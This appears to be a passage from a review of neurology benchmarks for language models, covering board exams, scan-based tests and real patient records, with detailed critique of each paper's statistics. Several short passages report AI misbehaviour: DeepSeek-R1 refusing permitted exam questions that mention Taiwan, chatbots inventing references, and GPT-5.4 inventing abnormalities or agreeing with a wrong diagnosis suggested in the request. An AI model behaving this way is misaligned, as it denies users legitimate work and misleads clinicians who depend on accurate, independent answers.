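| o1 | Reasoning | 90.9% | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | Reasoning | 87.7% | 86.7% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | General | 80.5% | 87.3% | 89.3% |
| LLaMA 3.3-70B | General | 69.5% | 73.4% | 89.2% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Medical | 65.9% | 68.8% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini | General | 60.7% | 73.4% | Not tested |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | General | 57.5% | 65.9% | Not tested |
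| Meditron-70B | Medical | 52.9% | 41.2% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Reasoning | 46.8% | 67.9% | Not tested |
| MedLLaMA3 | Medical | 46.8% | 54.9% | Not tested |

Five of the ten models scored above the 65% pass mark on their own, though the real exam includes images. All three medical models did worse than the general model LLaMA 3.3-70B. Sorka and colleagues take this as a sign that medical training alone doesn't help with complex reasoning. But Meditron dates from 2023 and LLaMA 3.3 from the end of 2024, so the gap partly reflects a year of general progress in language models.

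The weaker models usually gained most from the textbook, and Meditron lost almost 12 points. The gains probably overstate what a textbook would add elsewhere, because this one matched the exam's content closely. On the 155 neurological questions from MedQA, the textbook lowered LLaMA 3.3-70B's score from 76.8% to 74.8% and o1's from 96.8% to 94.8%, while GPT-4o's rose from 85.2% to 89.7%. (The paper's abstract gives LLaMA a gain of 1.4 points on MedQA, which contradicts its own results.)

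With five agents, LLaMA's score on the board exam rose from 69.5% to 89.2%, matching GPT-4o's system. On MedQA, the same change raised LLaMA's score by only 4.5 points, to 81.3%, while GPT-4o's system reached 94.8%. Much of LLaMA's gain on the board exam therefore seems to depend on having the right book to search. GPT-4o gained about nine points on both sets, so its improvement is more likely to carry over. The experiment can't separate the effect of the agents from that of repeated searching, because it didn't test a single model that could search several times.

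One of the paper's examples shows how a correct multiple-choice answer can hide a gap in the reasoning. A 70-year-old man on dialysis for diabetic kidney failure has become weak in all four limbs, and the question asks which of four treatments could lead to his recovery. The system correctly chose a kidney transplant. But according to one of the passages it had retrieved, a transplant may do little for nerve damage in diabetic patients with kidney failure, like this man. The checking agent approved the answer without resolving this conflict, which a good free-text answer would have had to address.

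The team's error analysis found similar problems. The checking agent could not detect when a relevant passage was missing, and it often reinforced the answering agent's mistakes. Of the few errors that remained, many involved questions whose official answer was debatable.

### Exams that include images

Neurologists rely heavily on scans, which the American and Israeli sets leave out. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on the Taiwan Neurology Board Examinations (2018–2024)* (Lin, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) includes them, and tests four models on all 1,715 questions from seven years of exams. In the true–false questions, candidates judge several statements and pick the option with the right combination. The last row of the table is calculated from the others.

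| Format | Questions | o1 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One best answer | 1,015 | 91% | 83% | 81% | 80% |
| Several correct answers | 200 | 83% | 69% | 71% | 67% |
| True–false combinations | 280 | 83% | 55% | 70% | 54% |
| With an image | 220 | 77% | 69% | 68% | 62% |
| All questions | 1,715 | 87% | 75% | 76% | 72% |

The paper gives o1's overall accuracy as 83.86%, which appears to be the unweighted average of its accuracy on the four question formats. Because more than half of the questions have one best answer, o1's accuracy across all questions is higher, at about 87%.

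The true–false questions separated the models best, with 29 points between the top and bottom scores, compared with 11 on the questions with one best answer. A candidate who is unsure about one statement can easily pick the wrong combination, whereas a single best answer is often easy to spot without thinking much about the alternatives. True–false questions may therefore stay useful for longer as models improve.

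DeepSeek-R1 scored 68% on the image questions, almost the same as GPT-4o. This is odd because GPT-4o received the images, while the chat interface for the two DeepSeek models mainly extracted text from uploaded screenshots and could not reliably interpret pictures. Lin and colleagues suggest that current models may share a weakness in visual reasoning. A simpler explanation is that many of the questions can be answered from their text alone. A team can check this by running the same model with and without the images and reporting the difference.

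All four models did worse on the 2024 exam, which had more image questions than earlier exams. The extra image questions may explain the drop, but the 2024 exam was also the newest and so the least likely to be in the models' training data.

DeepSeek-R1 also refused to answer questions that contained the word "Taiwan". There were three to nine of these each year, and it lost between 1.27% and 3.81% of the available marks by refusing them. A benchmark should report refusals separately from wrong answers, because a refusal may not reflect the model's knowledge. The paper's pairwise significance tests are less useful because they list the same values for GPT-4o against DeepSeek-V3 as for GPT-4o against o1 in every format, which is almost certainly a copying error.

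Images made a clearer difference in Turkey's board exams. Arslan, Terzi Kumandaş and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. large language models in neurology board examination*, gave three chatbots 803 questions from 2015 to 2024. The chatbots scored 85–87%, while human candidates averaged 65%, but the chatbots had no advantage on questions with images. Arslan and colleagues also asked the chatbots for a reference to support each answer, and three neurologists checked the references for the wrong answers. Gemini had invented 53.0% of these references and Copilot 42.1%.

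### New questions and newer models

*Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* (Almomani, Valaparla and colleagues, 2026) used 107 new text-only questions, which neurologists wrote to reduce the risk of contamination. Sixteen neurology residents (doctors training in the specialty) answered the same questions under exam conditions at one university in Texas.

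The residents averaged 64.9%. ChatGPT-5 scored 84.1%, ChatGPT-4o 81.3%, Gemini 2.5 77.6% and ChatGPT-4 68.2%. Four older models scored between 39.3% and 56.1%. ChatGPT-5 did slightly better on analytical questions (86%) than on recall questions (82%). In 2023, GPT-4 had done worse on the analytical questions in the American question bank, so this weakness may have lessened in newer models.

Each of the seven subspecialties has only 8 to 25 questions. Almomani and colleagues describe Bard's result in vascular neurology as their most unexpected finding, because the older model scored 84.6% and ChatGPT-5 only 76.9%. With 13 questions, that is a difference of one correct answer, 11 against 10. They also argue that ChatGPT improved predictably across subspecialties from one version to the next, while Gemini's progress was uneven, but seven small groups of questions are weak evidence for a difference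 between the two companies' models. Their recommendation to test each version before a hospital adopts it is sensible.

In April 2026, Cho and Sekaran tested newer models on 83 official sample questions for the UK's specialist neurology exam (*Comparison of Large Language Model Performance on the United Kingdom Neurology Specialty*, 2026). ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini Pro each answered 78 correctly (94.0%), and Claude Opus 4.6 answered 66 (79.5%). The real exam has 200 questions, and its pass mark in 2025 was 55.5%.

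Claude's lower score is unlikely to be due to chance. ChatGPT was right and Claude wrong on 13 questions, while Claude was right and ChatGPT wrong on only one. However, Cho and Sekaran state that ChatGPT and Gemini ran in "thinking mode", which gives a model more time to reason, but do not say the same of Claude. The difference in scores may therefore be due to the settings as much as to the models.

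These sample questions are public. In *Building Models of Neurological Language*, Watkins (2025) reported a much lower score of 58.0% for GPT-4 on almost the same number of questions (81) from the same source, the Royal College of Physicians' website. Contamination could explain some of the rise to 94.0%, but probably not all of it, because the score also rose by 16 points between ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-5 on the new questions from Texas, which no earlier model could have memorised.

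Watkins also had GPT-4 write multiple-choice questions from neurology textbooks, but these were a poor substitute for real exam questions. GPT-4 answered 91% of them correctly. Gemma-7b, a small model, scored 85.5% on them but only 44.4% on the real exam. Further training on neurology texts and questions raised Gemma's score on the textbook questions to as much as 96.6%, but every trained version did worse on the exam than the original model.

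### ADRD-Bench: exam questions about dementia

Zhao and colleagues searched 12 medical datasets for dementia questions and combined those from seven of them into the first part of ADRD-Bench. This part has 1,352 questions, 1,148 of them from MedMCQA. Most of the others are also multiple-choice, but 41 require the model to find errors in clinical notes or spot invented answers.

The second part has 149 new questions about caring for someone with dementia, 120 true or false and 29 multiple-choice. The team wrote them from teaching materials for families in the Aging Brain Care programme, an American model of dementia care. In a randomised trial, the programme reduced patients' behavioural symptoms and the strain on carers. Its lead designer reviewed every question.

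They tested 33 models. The table shows five of them, with MedMCQA, MedQA and the clinical notes as parts of the reused set.

| Model | MedMCQA (1,148) | MedQA (98) | Errors in notes (29) | All reused questions (1,352) | Caregiving (149) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.9% | 92.9% | 44.8% | 93.3% | 90.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.1% | 96.9% | 48.3% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91.8% | 94.9% | 62.1% | 91.3% | 92.6% |
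| GPT-5.2 | 89.8% | 88.8% | 93.1% | 89.6% | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.3 8B | 92.5% | 68.4% | 10.3% | 88.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 3.1 70B scored highest of all 33 models on the reused questions, and GPT-5.2 scored highest on caregiving. Zhao and colleagues suggest that general models may beat medical ones on the reused questions because they reason better. Another possible explanation is that some models had trained on the questions. Llama 3.3 8B, a small model, beat GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini on the MedMCQA questions but was at least 20 points behind each of them on MedQA. It had probably trained on MedMCQA's public questions and answers. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that earlier exposure could have raised some scores, but don't make this comparison.

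MedMCQA supplies 85% of the reused questions, so it largely decides the ranking. GPT-5.2 found the error in 27 of the 29 clinical notes, and Claude, the next best of the 33 models, found 18. Finding such errors is closer to clinical work than recalling a fact, but it accounts for only 2% of the score. The paper's separate results for each source are much more informative than the total.

The caregiving questions are the more original part, though random guessing would score 50% on the true-or-false ones. Some of the questions that most models got wrong are also open to dispute. One states that "the Alzheimer's patient" can't perform basic activities of daily living. The official answer is "false", because people in the early stages usually can, but 85% of the models answered "true". The statement doesn't specify the stage or whether it applies to every patient.

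In another question, a person with dementia breaks eye contact during a conversation. The official answer is to pause and try again in a few minutes, because the person may be overwhelmed. Most of the models (79%) chose to follow the person's gaze and move back into view. The paper interprets this as a failure to understand the goals of care. That may be right, but the official answer comes from one programme, and that programme's designer checked it. A panel of dementia specialists from outside the programme could judge whether the models' answer is also defensible.

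### What a board exam adds to a licensing exam

Board exams test deeper knowledge. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports scores above 95% for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on Japan's national medical exam. On the new neurology questions from Texas, ChatGPT-5 scored 84.1% and Gemini 2.5 scored 77.6%. Sorka and colleagues provide a fairer comparison because they ran the same models on both kinds of question. Without a textbook, o1, GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3-70B each scored 5–7 points lower on the board exam than on MedQA's neurological questions.

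Exams taken by real candidates can provide a much better human comparison than a question bank. *Evaluating AI Competence in Specialized Medicine* (Ros-Arlanzón, 2024) used a 2022 exam in which 120 qualified neurologists competed for 38 public posts in the Valencia region of Spain. The neurologists had a strong incentive to try hard, and their results are public. GPT-4 answered 63 of 77 questions correctly on its better attempt, which would have placed it 17th among 122 candidates, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. However, 12 of the questions tested health law rather than neurology. Three more had been removed as faulty, and those faults would have been easy to miss without real candidates to complain about them.

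The Spanish exam subtracts a third of a mark for each wrong answer and nothing for a blank. The instructions explained this and advised skipping questions when unsure, but the models answered every one. Most benchmarks award zero for both a wrong answer and a blank, so skipping a question when unsure never improves a model's score.

The scores by subspecialty are imprecise because each is based on few questions. On the Israeli exam, LLaMA 3.3-70B's score for headache and dizziness fell from 100% to 50% when it had the textbook, but this topic had only four questions. Elsewhere, the paper gives the model's score without the textbook as 86%, which is impossible with four questions. Even the largest group, about 67 questions on nerve and muscle disease, has a margin of error of roughly 10 points for a model that scores 80%. A department can use these results to decide what to test next, but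 not to conclude that a model is safe for epilepsy and unsafe for stroke.

Saturation is already a problem for the smaller sets. ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini each missed five of the 83 UK questions, including three in common, so their scores don't show which is better. The Taiwanese set is large enough to detect smaller differences, but anyone using it now should first check how much room current models have to improve.

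Board exams also use prepared vignettes and answer options, as licensing exams do. In one of the UK questions, a 54-year-old woman has felt dizzy for a week, since a road accident, and feels worst when she first sits up in the morning. The official answer is a harmless disorder of the inner ear, which ChatGPT chose. Gemini chose a tear in an artery of the neck. The inner-ear disorder is more likely, but a tear can follow a neck injury and cause a stroke. A neurologist would consider both and decide whether she needed a scan of the arteries, but the question's format didn't allow either model to do that.

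## Neurology benchmarks made from patient cases and scans

Board exam questions usually describe scans in words. In a clinic, a doctor has to notice a white patch on the image, decide whether it is new, and connect it with the patient's symptoms. Several newer benchmarks test parts of this work with real patients' scans and records. Most of the models they test are vision-language models, which accept images as well as text.

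### Neural-MedBench: 120 difficult cases

In *Beyond Classification Accuracy*, Jing, Jia and colleagues (2025) present Neural-MedBench, which has 120 neurology cases and, by their count, 200 tasks. They started with more than 2,000 candidates from four sources: ADNI and OASIS, which are research collections of brain scans, mainly from people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy older people; Radiopaedia, a website where radiologists publish teaching cases; and case reports from *JAMA Neurology*. Radiopaedia supplied the largest share, although the published percentages add up to 109%.

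The team first dropped candidate cases without enough images or history. Two senior neurologists and a neuroradiologist then picked cases that were plausible, difficult and instructive. They wrote a reference answer for each case with the diagnosis, the alternatives, a description of the damage and the reasoning. They settled disagreements by discussion. Finally, the team removed cases that were easy for baseline models, which lowers the scores of similar models.

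There are three types of task. In differential diagnosis (29% of tasks), the model ranks possible conditions and justifies the order. In lesion recognition (25%), it names the type of damage and its location. In rationale generation (46%), it explains a diagnosis. The team also sorted the tasks into three levels:

- **Direct diagnosis** uses cases with classic signs, mostly visible in one kind of data, such as an obvious tumour on an MRI scan.
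- **Complex diagnosis** requires the model to combine at least two kinds of data. In one case, the cause lies in the patient's drug history and the effect is visible on the scan.
- **Multi-round dialogue** gives the model new information over several turns, and it has to revise its diagnosis.

An exam could include the first kind of case with a picture, but a question with one correct answer cannot test whether a model revises its answer when given the next result.

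GPT-4o is instructed to grade each answer yes or no, depending on whether it includes the main condition in the reference answer. Three neurologists also scored 100 answers, and their scores correlated with GPT-4o's at above 0.9. This suggests that GPT-4o ranks answers much as neurologists do, but doesn't show that it is as strict. The main results report only correct diagnoses and text similarity. They don't separately score the quality of explanations, though nearly half of the tasks ask for one.

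### Did the doctors beat the models?

Sixteen models, five medical students and five senior physicians took the test. The table gives correct first answers for four of the models and both groups of people. The last column is the sum of the other three.

| | Direct (30) | Complex (60) | Dialogue (200) | All (290) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11 (36.7%) | 17 (28.3%) | 39 (19.5%) | 67 (23.1%) |
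| MedGemma | 9 (30.0%) | 11 (18.3%) | 21 (10.5%) | 41 (14.1%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 (30.0%) | 9 (15.0%) | 23 (11.5%) | 41 (14.1%) |
| GPT-4o | 6 (20.0%) | 5 (8.3%) | 17 (8.5%) | 28 (9.7%) |
| Senior physicians | 12 (40.0%) | 21 (35.0%) | 30 (15.0%) | 63 (21.7%) |
| Medical students | 1 (3.3%) | 2 (3.3%) | 12 (6.0%) | 15 (5.2%) |

Jing and colleagues draw two conclusions that their own table contradicts. They name MedGemma, a medical model from Google, as the best performer on direct diagnosis, but GPT-5 beat it at every level. They also conclude that clinicians consistently outperform even the strongest models, but GPT-5 did better than the physicians in dialogue and was four ahead over all the tasks, which is far too little to show that either is better. The physicians did better on complex cases. On direct diagnosis they solved one more case than GPT-5, and the 95% intervals are nearly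 the same, about 25–58% for the physicians and 22–54% for GPT-5.

The paper also says that medical students did better than models in dialogue because they were willing to correct themselves. But in the table, ten of the 16 models solved more dialogue tasks than the students did.

The number of tasks is uncertain too. The counts and percentages in the paper imply groups of 30, 60 and 200, which total 290 tasks rather than 200. The benchmark's website, NeuralMedBench's *VLMs Neurology Diagnosis Ranking* (2025), lists groups of 80, 20 and 100. These add up to 200 but don't fit the best scores printed beside them. No whole number of correct answers out of 80 gives 46.7%, but 14 out of 30 does. Likewise, none out of 100 gives 18.5%, but 37 out of 200 does. Anyone using the benchmark should first count the tasks in the downloaded files. It is also unclear how the answers of five physicians became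 a single "12 out of 30", and one caption attributes that result to one board-certified neurologist.

The physicians' low score on the easiest level is harder to explain. These cases are supposed to have classic, unambiguous signs, yet the senior physicians missed 18 of the 30. For comparison, *Item-Level Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models in Neuroradiology* (2026) used 106 multiple-choice questions with images, also from Radiopaedia. Expert neuroradiologists answered 91.5% of them correctly, GPT-5 about 68% and Gemini 2.5 about 70%. Some difference is expected, because answer options make a question much easier and neuroradiologists specialize in reading scans. But when specialists fail most of the straightforward cases, a new panel should check the reference answers.

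Some of the answers may depend on fine distinctions. In several of the failures shown in the paper, a model answered "mild cognitive impairment" and the grader marked it wrong. Mild cognitive impairment differs from dementia mainly in how well the person copes with daily life, which a scan does not show.

### Do hard cases measure something different?

Jing and colleagues divide medical benchmarks into tests of breadth, with many simple items, and tests of depth, with a few demanding cases. They argue that scores on the two are largely uncorrelated, because models that do well on broad tests do badly on Neural-MedBench, a test of depth.

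Lower scores on Neural-MedBench than on a broad test don't show whether the two are correlated. If every model scored exactly half as much on Neural-MedBench, the correlation would be perfect. Testing the claim would require checking whether the 16 models rank in a similar order on both kinds of test. The published results suggest that they might, because newer models in the GPT, Gemini and Claude families did at least as well as their predecessors on both direct and complex cases, as is usual on broad tests.

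The error analysis is more useful. Two neurologists each sorted 100 randomly chosen wrong answers by their main cause, with a kappa of 0.82.

| Main cause | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| The model noted the right findings but drew the wrong conclusion | 51 |
| It missed or misread something in the image | 27 |
| It reported a finding that was not in the image | 13 |
| It lacked a piece of medical knowledge | 9 |

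The paper concludes from this that the bottleneck is reasoning rather than perception. Reasoning errors are the largest category, but a model that reports a shifted brain where there is none has also misread the image. If those errors are counted as misreadings, 40 errors began with the image and 51 with the reasoning, a difference that could easily be chance in a sample of 100. Some of the "right findings" may also have come from the written history rather than the scan. Running the same cases without the images would help to settle this.

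Neural-MedBench is cheap to run. Processing its images with GPT-4o costs about $2.50 in tokens, compared with $320 for OmniMedVQA, a broad benchmark. It is worth a department's time as a source of difficult cases on which to read a model's full answers, but its percentage scores are a poor basis for ranking models or comparing them with doctors.

### NeuroVLM-Bench: one image at a time

Trojachanec Dineva, Andonov and colleagues (2026) prioritised size over difficulty in *NeuroVLM-Bench*, which combines seven public datasets into 29,538 images of normal brains and brains with tumours, multiple sclerosis, stroke or other abnormalities. Each task gives the model one two-dimensional image and no patient history. The model fills in a form with the type of scan, the MRI sequence (a setting that determines which tissues look bright), the viewing angle, the diagnosis, its subtype and the model's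 confidence.

Including normal brains is an advantage over exam questions, in which something is nearly always wrong with the patient. The form also lets researchers compare a model's confidence with its accuracy. In the final round, the average gap between the two was about 23 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 14 for the older Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Twenty models answered questions about 30% of the images. The more promising ones went on to another 45%, and nine finalists competed on the remaining 25%. The main score, macro-F1, is the average of the F1 scores for the five diagnoses and has a maximum of 1. F1 combines the share of a model's positive diagnoses that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in the final round with 0.577, just ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash with 0.564. In the earlier rounds, the leading models recognised the type of scan almost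 perfectly, but the best F1 for the subtype of disease was about 0.32.

Some models lost points for formatting errors unrelated to neurology. In the first round, about 13% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's forms and 16% of Grok 4's counted as wrong because they broke the required format. The averaging also gives great weight to a small group, "Other abnormalities", which determines a fifth of the score but has only 257 images, or about 64 in the final round.

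More seriously, the type of scan reveals much of the diagnosis. This table, calculated from the published counts, shows how the diagnoses are distributed. FLAIR, T1 and T2 are MRI sequences, and contrast is a dye that makes some abnormal tissue stand out.

| Type of image | Tumour | Multiple sclerosis | Stroke | Other | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 0 | 0 | 6,563 | 0 | 4,557 |
| MRI, FLAIR | 0 | 1,411 | 0 | 0 | 2,016 |
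| MRI, T1 with contrast | 6,344 | 0 | 0 | 48 | 0 |
| MRI, T1 without contrast | 2,269 | 0 | 0 | 152 | 523 |
| MRI, T2 | 2,002 | 0 | 0 | 57 | 562 |
| MRI, sequence not recorded | 1,534 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,500 |

No CT image in the set shows a tumour, and every MRI image with contrast shows something abnormal. A program that recognised only the type of image and always gave the most common diagnosis for that type would be right on 70.2% of the set. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on about 74% of the final images.

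The models had not been shown these patterns when they answered without examples, so those scores do not necessarily depend on them. In another part of the final round, each model was first given 20 labelled images, four for each diagnosis, and several models improved. Some of that improvement could have come from learning that CT scans in these datasets tend to show strokes. Training a model on the datasets creates the same problem on a larger scale, and the model might do badly in a hospital, where CT scans also show tumours.

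A specialist should also check the labels. The tumour group includes 145 images of tuberculomas, which are lumps caused by tuberculosis, so a model that correctly suspects an infection would be marked wrong. Many images also come from the same person. The multiple sclerosis dataset has 3,427 images from 131 people, about 26 each, but the published confidence intervals treat every image as independent and are therefore too narrow.

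### BrainTRACE: comparing scans over time

For a patient with a tumour or multiple sclerosis, the main question is often whether anything has changed since the last scan. BrainTRACE, the benchmark whose automatic grader missed about half of the critical errors, tests whether models can answer that question. Lan and colleagues built its 7,273 questions from the records of 1,778 patients, each with at least three MRI examinations. The records come from MR-RATE, a public collection of brain and spine scans with radiologists' reports. The reference answers come from these reports and from software that measures brain structures. The models see only the images and the question.

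The questions range from naming the viewing angle to judging whether a tumour is responding to treatment. Most have a fixed answer, but about 1,700 require free text. Another 70 cases have six steps each, in which the model must locate the main abnormality, identify the first change, describe it, trace how the amount of disease developed, give its latest state and write an overall conclusion.

| Task | Best model | Score |
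|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers, from ordinary pictures | GPT-5 | 41.9% |
| Fixed answers, from a series of slices through the brain | GPT-5.4 | 42.2% |
| Free-text answers | GPT-5.4 | 19.8% |
| Single steps of the 70 cases | GPT-5 mini | 24.5% |
| Whole cases, with all six steps right | GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.4% |

Accuracy on the questions with fixed answers varied widely by question type. GPT-5 answered 88.8% of the questions about the MRI sequence or the viewing angle correctly, but only 10.7% of those about the number or size of abnormalities. After adjusting for guessing, it was slightly better at comparing two scans than at describing one, scoring 14 and 12 on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. The gap in raw accuracy was wider (45.6% and 32.9%) because the comparison questions have fewer answer options, so guesses are more often correct.

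Low accuracy on single steps is enough to predict a case score near zero, though Lan and colleagues take the 1.4% as a sign that models can manage single steps but cannot combine them. A model that gets each step right 24.5% of the time, independently of the others, would complete about one case in 4,600. Even at 80% per step, it would complete only 26% of cases. The 1.4% is one case out of 70, and one of the two models that achieved it, the small Qwen2.5-VL-7B, passed only 9.3% of the steps. The case score therefore adds little to the step score until models improve a great deal.

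To check that the questions are answerable, a cancer specialist worked through ten cases and got all six steps right in eight of them. The specialist had multiple-choice options, which the models did not, so the result can't serve as a human baseline.

BrainTRACE includes the check that Neural-MedBench needs, which is to ask questions again with some of the evidence missing. It used 120 fixed-answer questions, and GPT-5.4 had answered exactly half of them correctly the first time.

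| Evidence | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Only one MRI sequence (T2) | 38.3% | 29.2% |
| Only the latest examination | 26.7% | 12.5% |
| No images | 9.2% | 15.0% |

GPT-5.4 lost 23 points without the earlier examinations, so it was evidently using them. The 12-point loss with a single sequence is weaker evidence. GPT-5.4 averages only about 41% on the fixed-answer questions, so its 50% on the selected questions probably included some lucky guesses, and it might have scored lower on a second attempt even with all the images. Repeating the test with the full evidence would have shown how much lower. The score without images is also lower than it would have been if the model had guessed, because declining to answer counted as wrong.

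That rule probably also explains some of the most unusual scores. Claude Opus 4.6 answered only 1.2% of the slice questions correctly, far below chance, but nearly matched the best model on the steps of the 70 cases. Refusals or formatting errors are a more likely cause than an inability to read slices.

Radiologists' reports are practical reference answers, but they don't describe everything in the images. A radiologist monitoring a tumour may leave out a harmless old scar. If a model mentions the scar and the grader considers the claim both unsupported and important, the whole answer fails.

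### The same model on a newer test

In November 2026, a newer benchmark gave very different results on how well models follow changes over time. In *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026) describe Neuro-VL, a model trained at the University of Michigan on nearly a million brain imaging studies. To test it, they built NeuroBench from recent Michigan scans and 24 public datasets. The benchmark has 31,975 fixed-answer questions and 3,933 report-writing tasks. A separate part has 734 pairs of scans, each pair from an earlier and a later examination of the same patient.

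| Questions about pairs of scans | Neuro-VL | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Whether the disease is getting better or worse | 96.9% | 86.5% |

On BrainTRACE's questions about how a disease develops, GPT-5.4 scored 32.0%, 54 points lower than on the other benchmark's task of almost the same name. BrainTRACE's questions cover at least three examinations instead of two, and the patients, wording and answer options also differ. Neither score is a general measure of GPT-5.4's ability to follow a disease. A department that needs this ability would have to read both sets of questions and decide which are closer to its own.

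Neuro-VL also beat GPT-5.4 in 16 of 17 comparisons on single examinations, by an average of 15.9 points. Some of the scans came from the hospital where Neuro-VL was trained, which gave it an advantage, but it also led on most of the scans from elsewhere. Its lead was largest among children, where it scored 89.2% and GPT-5.4 scored 61.8%. A general model's overall score may therefore be a poor guide to its performance in a children's hospital.

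Zhao, Rao and colleagues tested the models' responses to misleading requests, using 320 examinations that radiologists had reported as normal. With a neutral request, GPT-5.4 avoided inventing a significant abnormality in 87.7% of them. This fell to 64.1% when the request was worded as if there were one, and to 51.4% when it also included a location. Neuro-VL stayed above 95% throughout.

In another experiment, with 246 scans of tumours or strokes, the request included a diagnosis. GPT-5.4's interpretation fitted the true diagnosis in 99.6% of cases when the suggestion was right and in 44.5% when it was wrong. The drop overstates the harm done by the wrong suggestion, because a request with the right suggestion had already supplied the answer. Neuro-VL's training had included examples of correcting false assumptions, which gave it practice at this kind of test. The finding still matters for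 any clinic that receives letters like the one about the 52-year-old teacher, in which the family doctor suggests the wrong disease, because a model that agrees with such letters more than half the time would be of little use as a second opinion.

GPT-5.4 is the newest general model in the BrainTRACE and NeuroBench results, and Neural-MedBench tested only GPT-5 and its contemporaries. *InclusionMed* already includes the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, so the scores here probably understate what current models can do with scans, but the size of the difference is unknown without testing those models on these benchmarks.

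### Locating a stroke from symptoms alone

*Symptom-Only Localization of Brainstem Ischemia Using Large Language Models Versus Neurologists* (2026) tests localisation by itself, and takes the reference answer from a scan rather than from the opinion of a panel. In an exam question, localisation is usually an unstated step on the way to a diagnosis, and a candidate can skip it by recognising the disease.

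The study used the records of 109 patients with a stroke in one part of the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord. The brainstem's three parts, from top to bottom, are the midbrain, the pons and the medulla. Nerve pathways lie so close together there that strokes in different places can cause similar symptoms. Six OpenAI models and three neurologists received a list of each patient's symptoms, typically six, and chose the stroke's location from six options, the left and right sides of each part.

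The table shows correct answers for the three most accurate models and the neurologists. The last two columns are percentages. The final column is calculated from the counts and weights the three parts equally.

| | Pons (77) | Midbrain (16) | Medulla (16) | All patients | Average of the three parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53 | 6 | 2 | 56.0% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4 | 57 | 3 | 1 | 56.0% | 33.0% |
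| GPT-5 | 42 | 6 | 5 | 48.6% | 41.1% |
| Neurologist 1 | 37 | 2 | 1 | 36.7% | 22.3% |
| Neurologist 2 | 23 | 9 | 3 | 32.1% | 35.0% |
| Neurologist 3 | 28 | 6 | 6 | 36.7% | 37.1% |
| Always "right pons" | 41 | 0 | 0 | 37.6% | 17.7% |

GPT-4 and GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, well above the neurologists'. But 77 of the 109 strokes were in the pons, 41 of them on the right, so answering "right pons" every time would have scored 37.6%, higher than any of the three neurologists. Kappa, which corrects for this kind of success, was 0.291 for GPT-4o, 0.212 for GPT-4 and 0.108–0.151 for the neurologists. Both models still did better than the neurologists on this measure, though none of the values is high.

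GPT-4's result depends heavily on strokes in the pons. Outside it, GPT-4 located four strokes out of 32, while two of the neurologists each located 12. GPT-4 scores below both of them when the three parts are weighted equally. Favouring the pons can be reasonable, since a doctor should also consider where strokes usually occur. But a test of localisation should include more cases from the rarer sites, or at least report each site separately, as this study does. The two smaller groups have only 16 patients each, too few for a reliable ranking within either.

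The localisation scores of o3 (34.9%) and o3-pro (10.1%) do not establish that reasoning models are worse at this task. Guessing among six locations would score about 17%, so o3-pro's low score may have a cause other than poor ability in neurology. The researchers found no systematic error in its raw answers, but they could not rule out a technical fault. The two reasoning models also had different instructions from the rest, and each model answered only once.

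The neurologists were also at a disadvantage because they worked from a standardised list. They could not retest a doubtful reflex or ask which symptom came first, as they could have at the bedside.

### Records from real admissions

A small study in Milan used patients' original records instead of turning them into lists. From 56 consecutive patients admitted to a neurology ward in the summer of 2023, researchers selected the 28 who had been admitted to find a diagnosis. In September 2024, they pasted each patient's unedited emergency record and medical history into the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini and asked for the most likely diagnosis and suitable tests. They then compared both the chatbots' replies and the admitting neurologist's written suspected diagnosis with the diagnosis at discharge.

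The neurologists were right in 21 cases (75%), ChatGPT in 15 (54%) and Gemini in 13 (46%). The neurologists were right in six cases that ChatGPT got wrong and eight that Gemini got wrong, and neither model was right in any case that the neurologists got wrong. The sample is small, but if the neurologists and each model were equally accurate, results this one-sided would occur about 3% of the time for ChatGPT and 1% for Gemini.

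Raw records keep the irrelevant details that exam vignettes leave out, and they also let researchers check whether a model recommends too many tests. Gemini did so in 25% of cases and ChatGPT in about 17%, and each suggested the right basic tests in only 55%. An exam question about the best next test can't detect excessive testing because it allows only one choice.

The comparison favours the neurologists in two ways. They had examined the patients, while the models had only written notes. The discharge diagnosis also came from the same ward, whose doctors knew what the admitting neurologist suspected and may have been influenced by it. The models were the free versions available in 2024, and they received the cases one after another in a single conversation, so an earlier case could have affected the answer to a later one. The result is weak evidence about current models, but the method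 is easy to repeat with them.

One of the 28 patients shows why such cases belong in a neurology benchmark. The neurologist, ChatGPT and Gemini all suspected a stroke, but the patient had damage to the radial nerve, which runs down the arm and controls the muscles that lift the wrist. Either condition can weaken the hand, and telling them apart depends on checking exactly which muscles are weak.

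## Benchmarks for cardiology, ophthalmology, psychiatry and spine surgery

Neurology benchmarks focus on scans and the location of damage because neurologists focus on them too, but other specialists work differently. A cardiologist may treat a patient in an emergency and then adjust their medicines for years. An ophthalmologist can look directly at the diseased tissue, while a psychiatrist has no scan or blood test that settles most diagnoses. A spine surgeon has to know exactly which vertebra to operate on. Some benchmarks in these fields test this kind of work, but others are still mostly exam questions.

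### Cardiology: 13 tasks from one hospital

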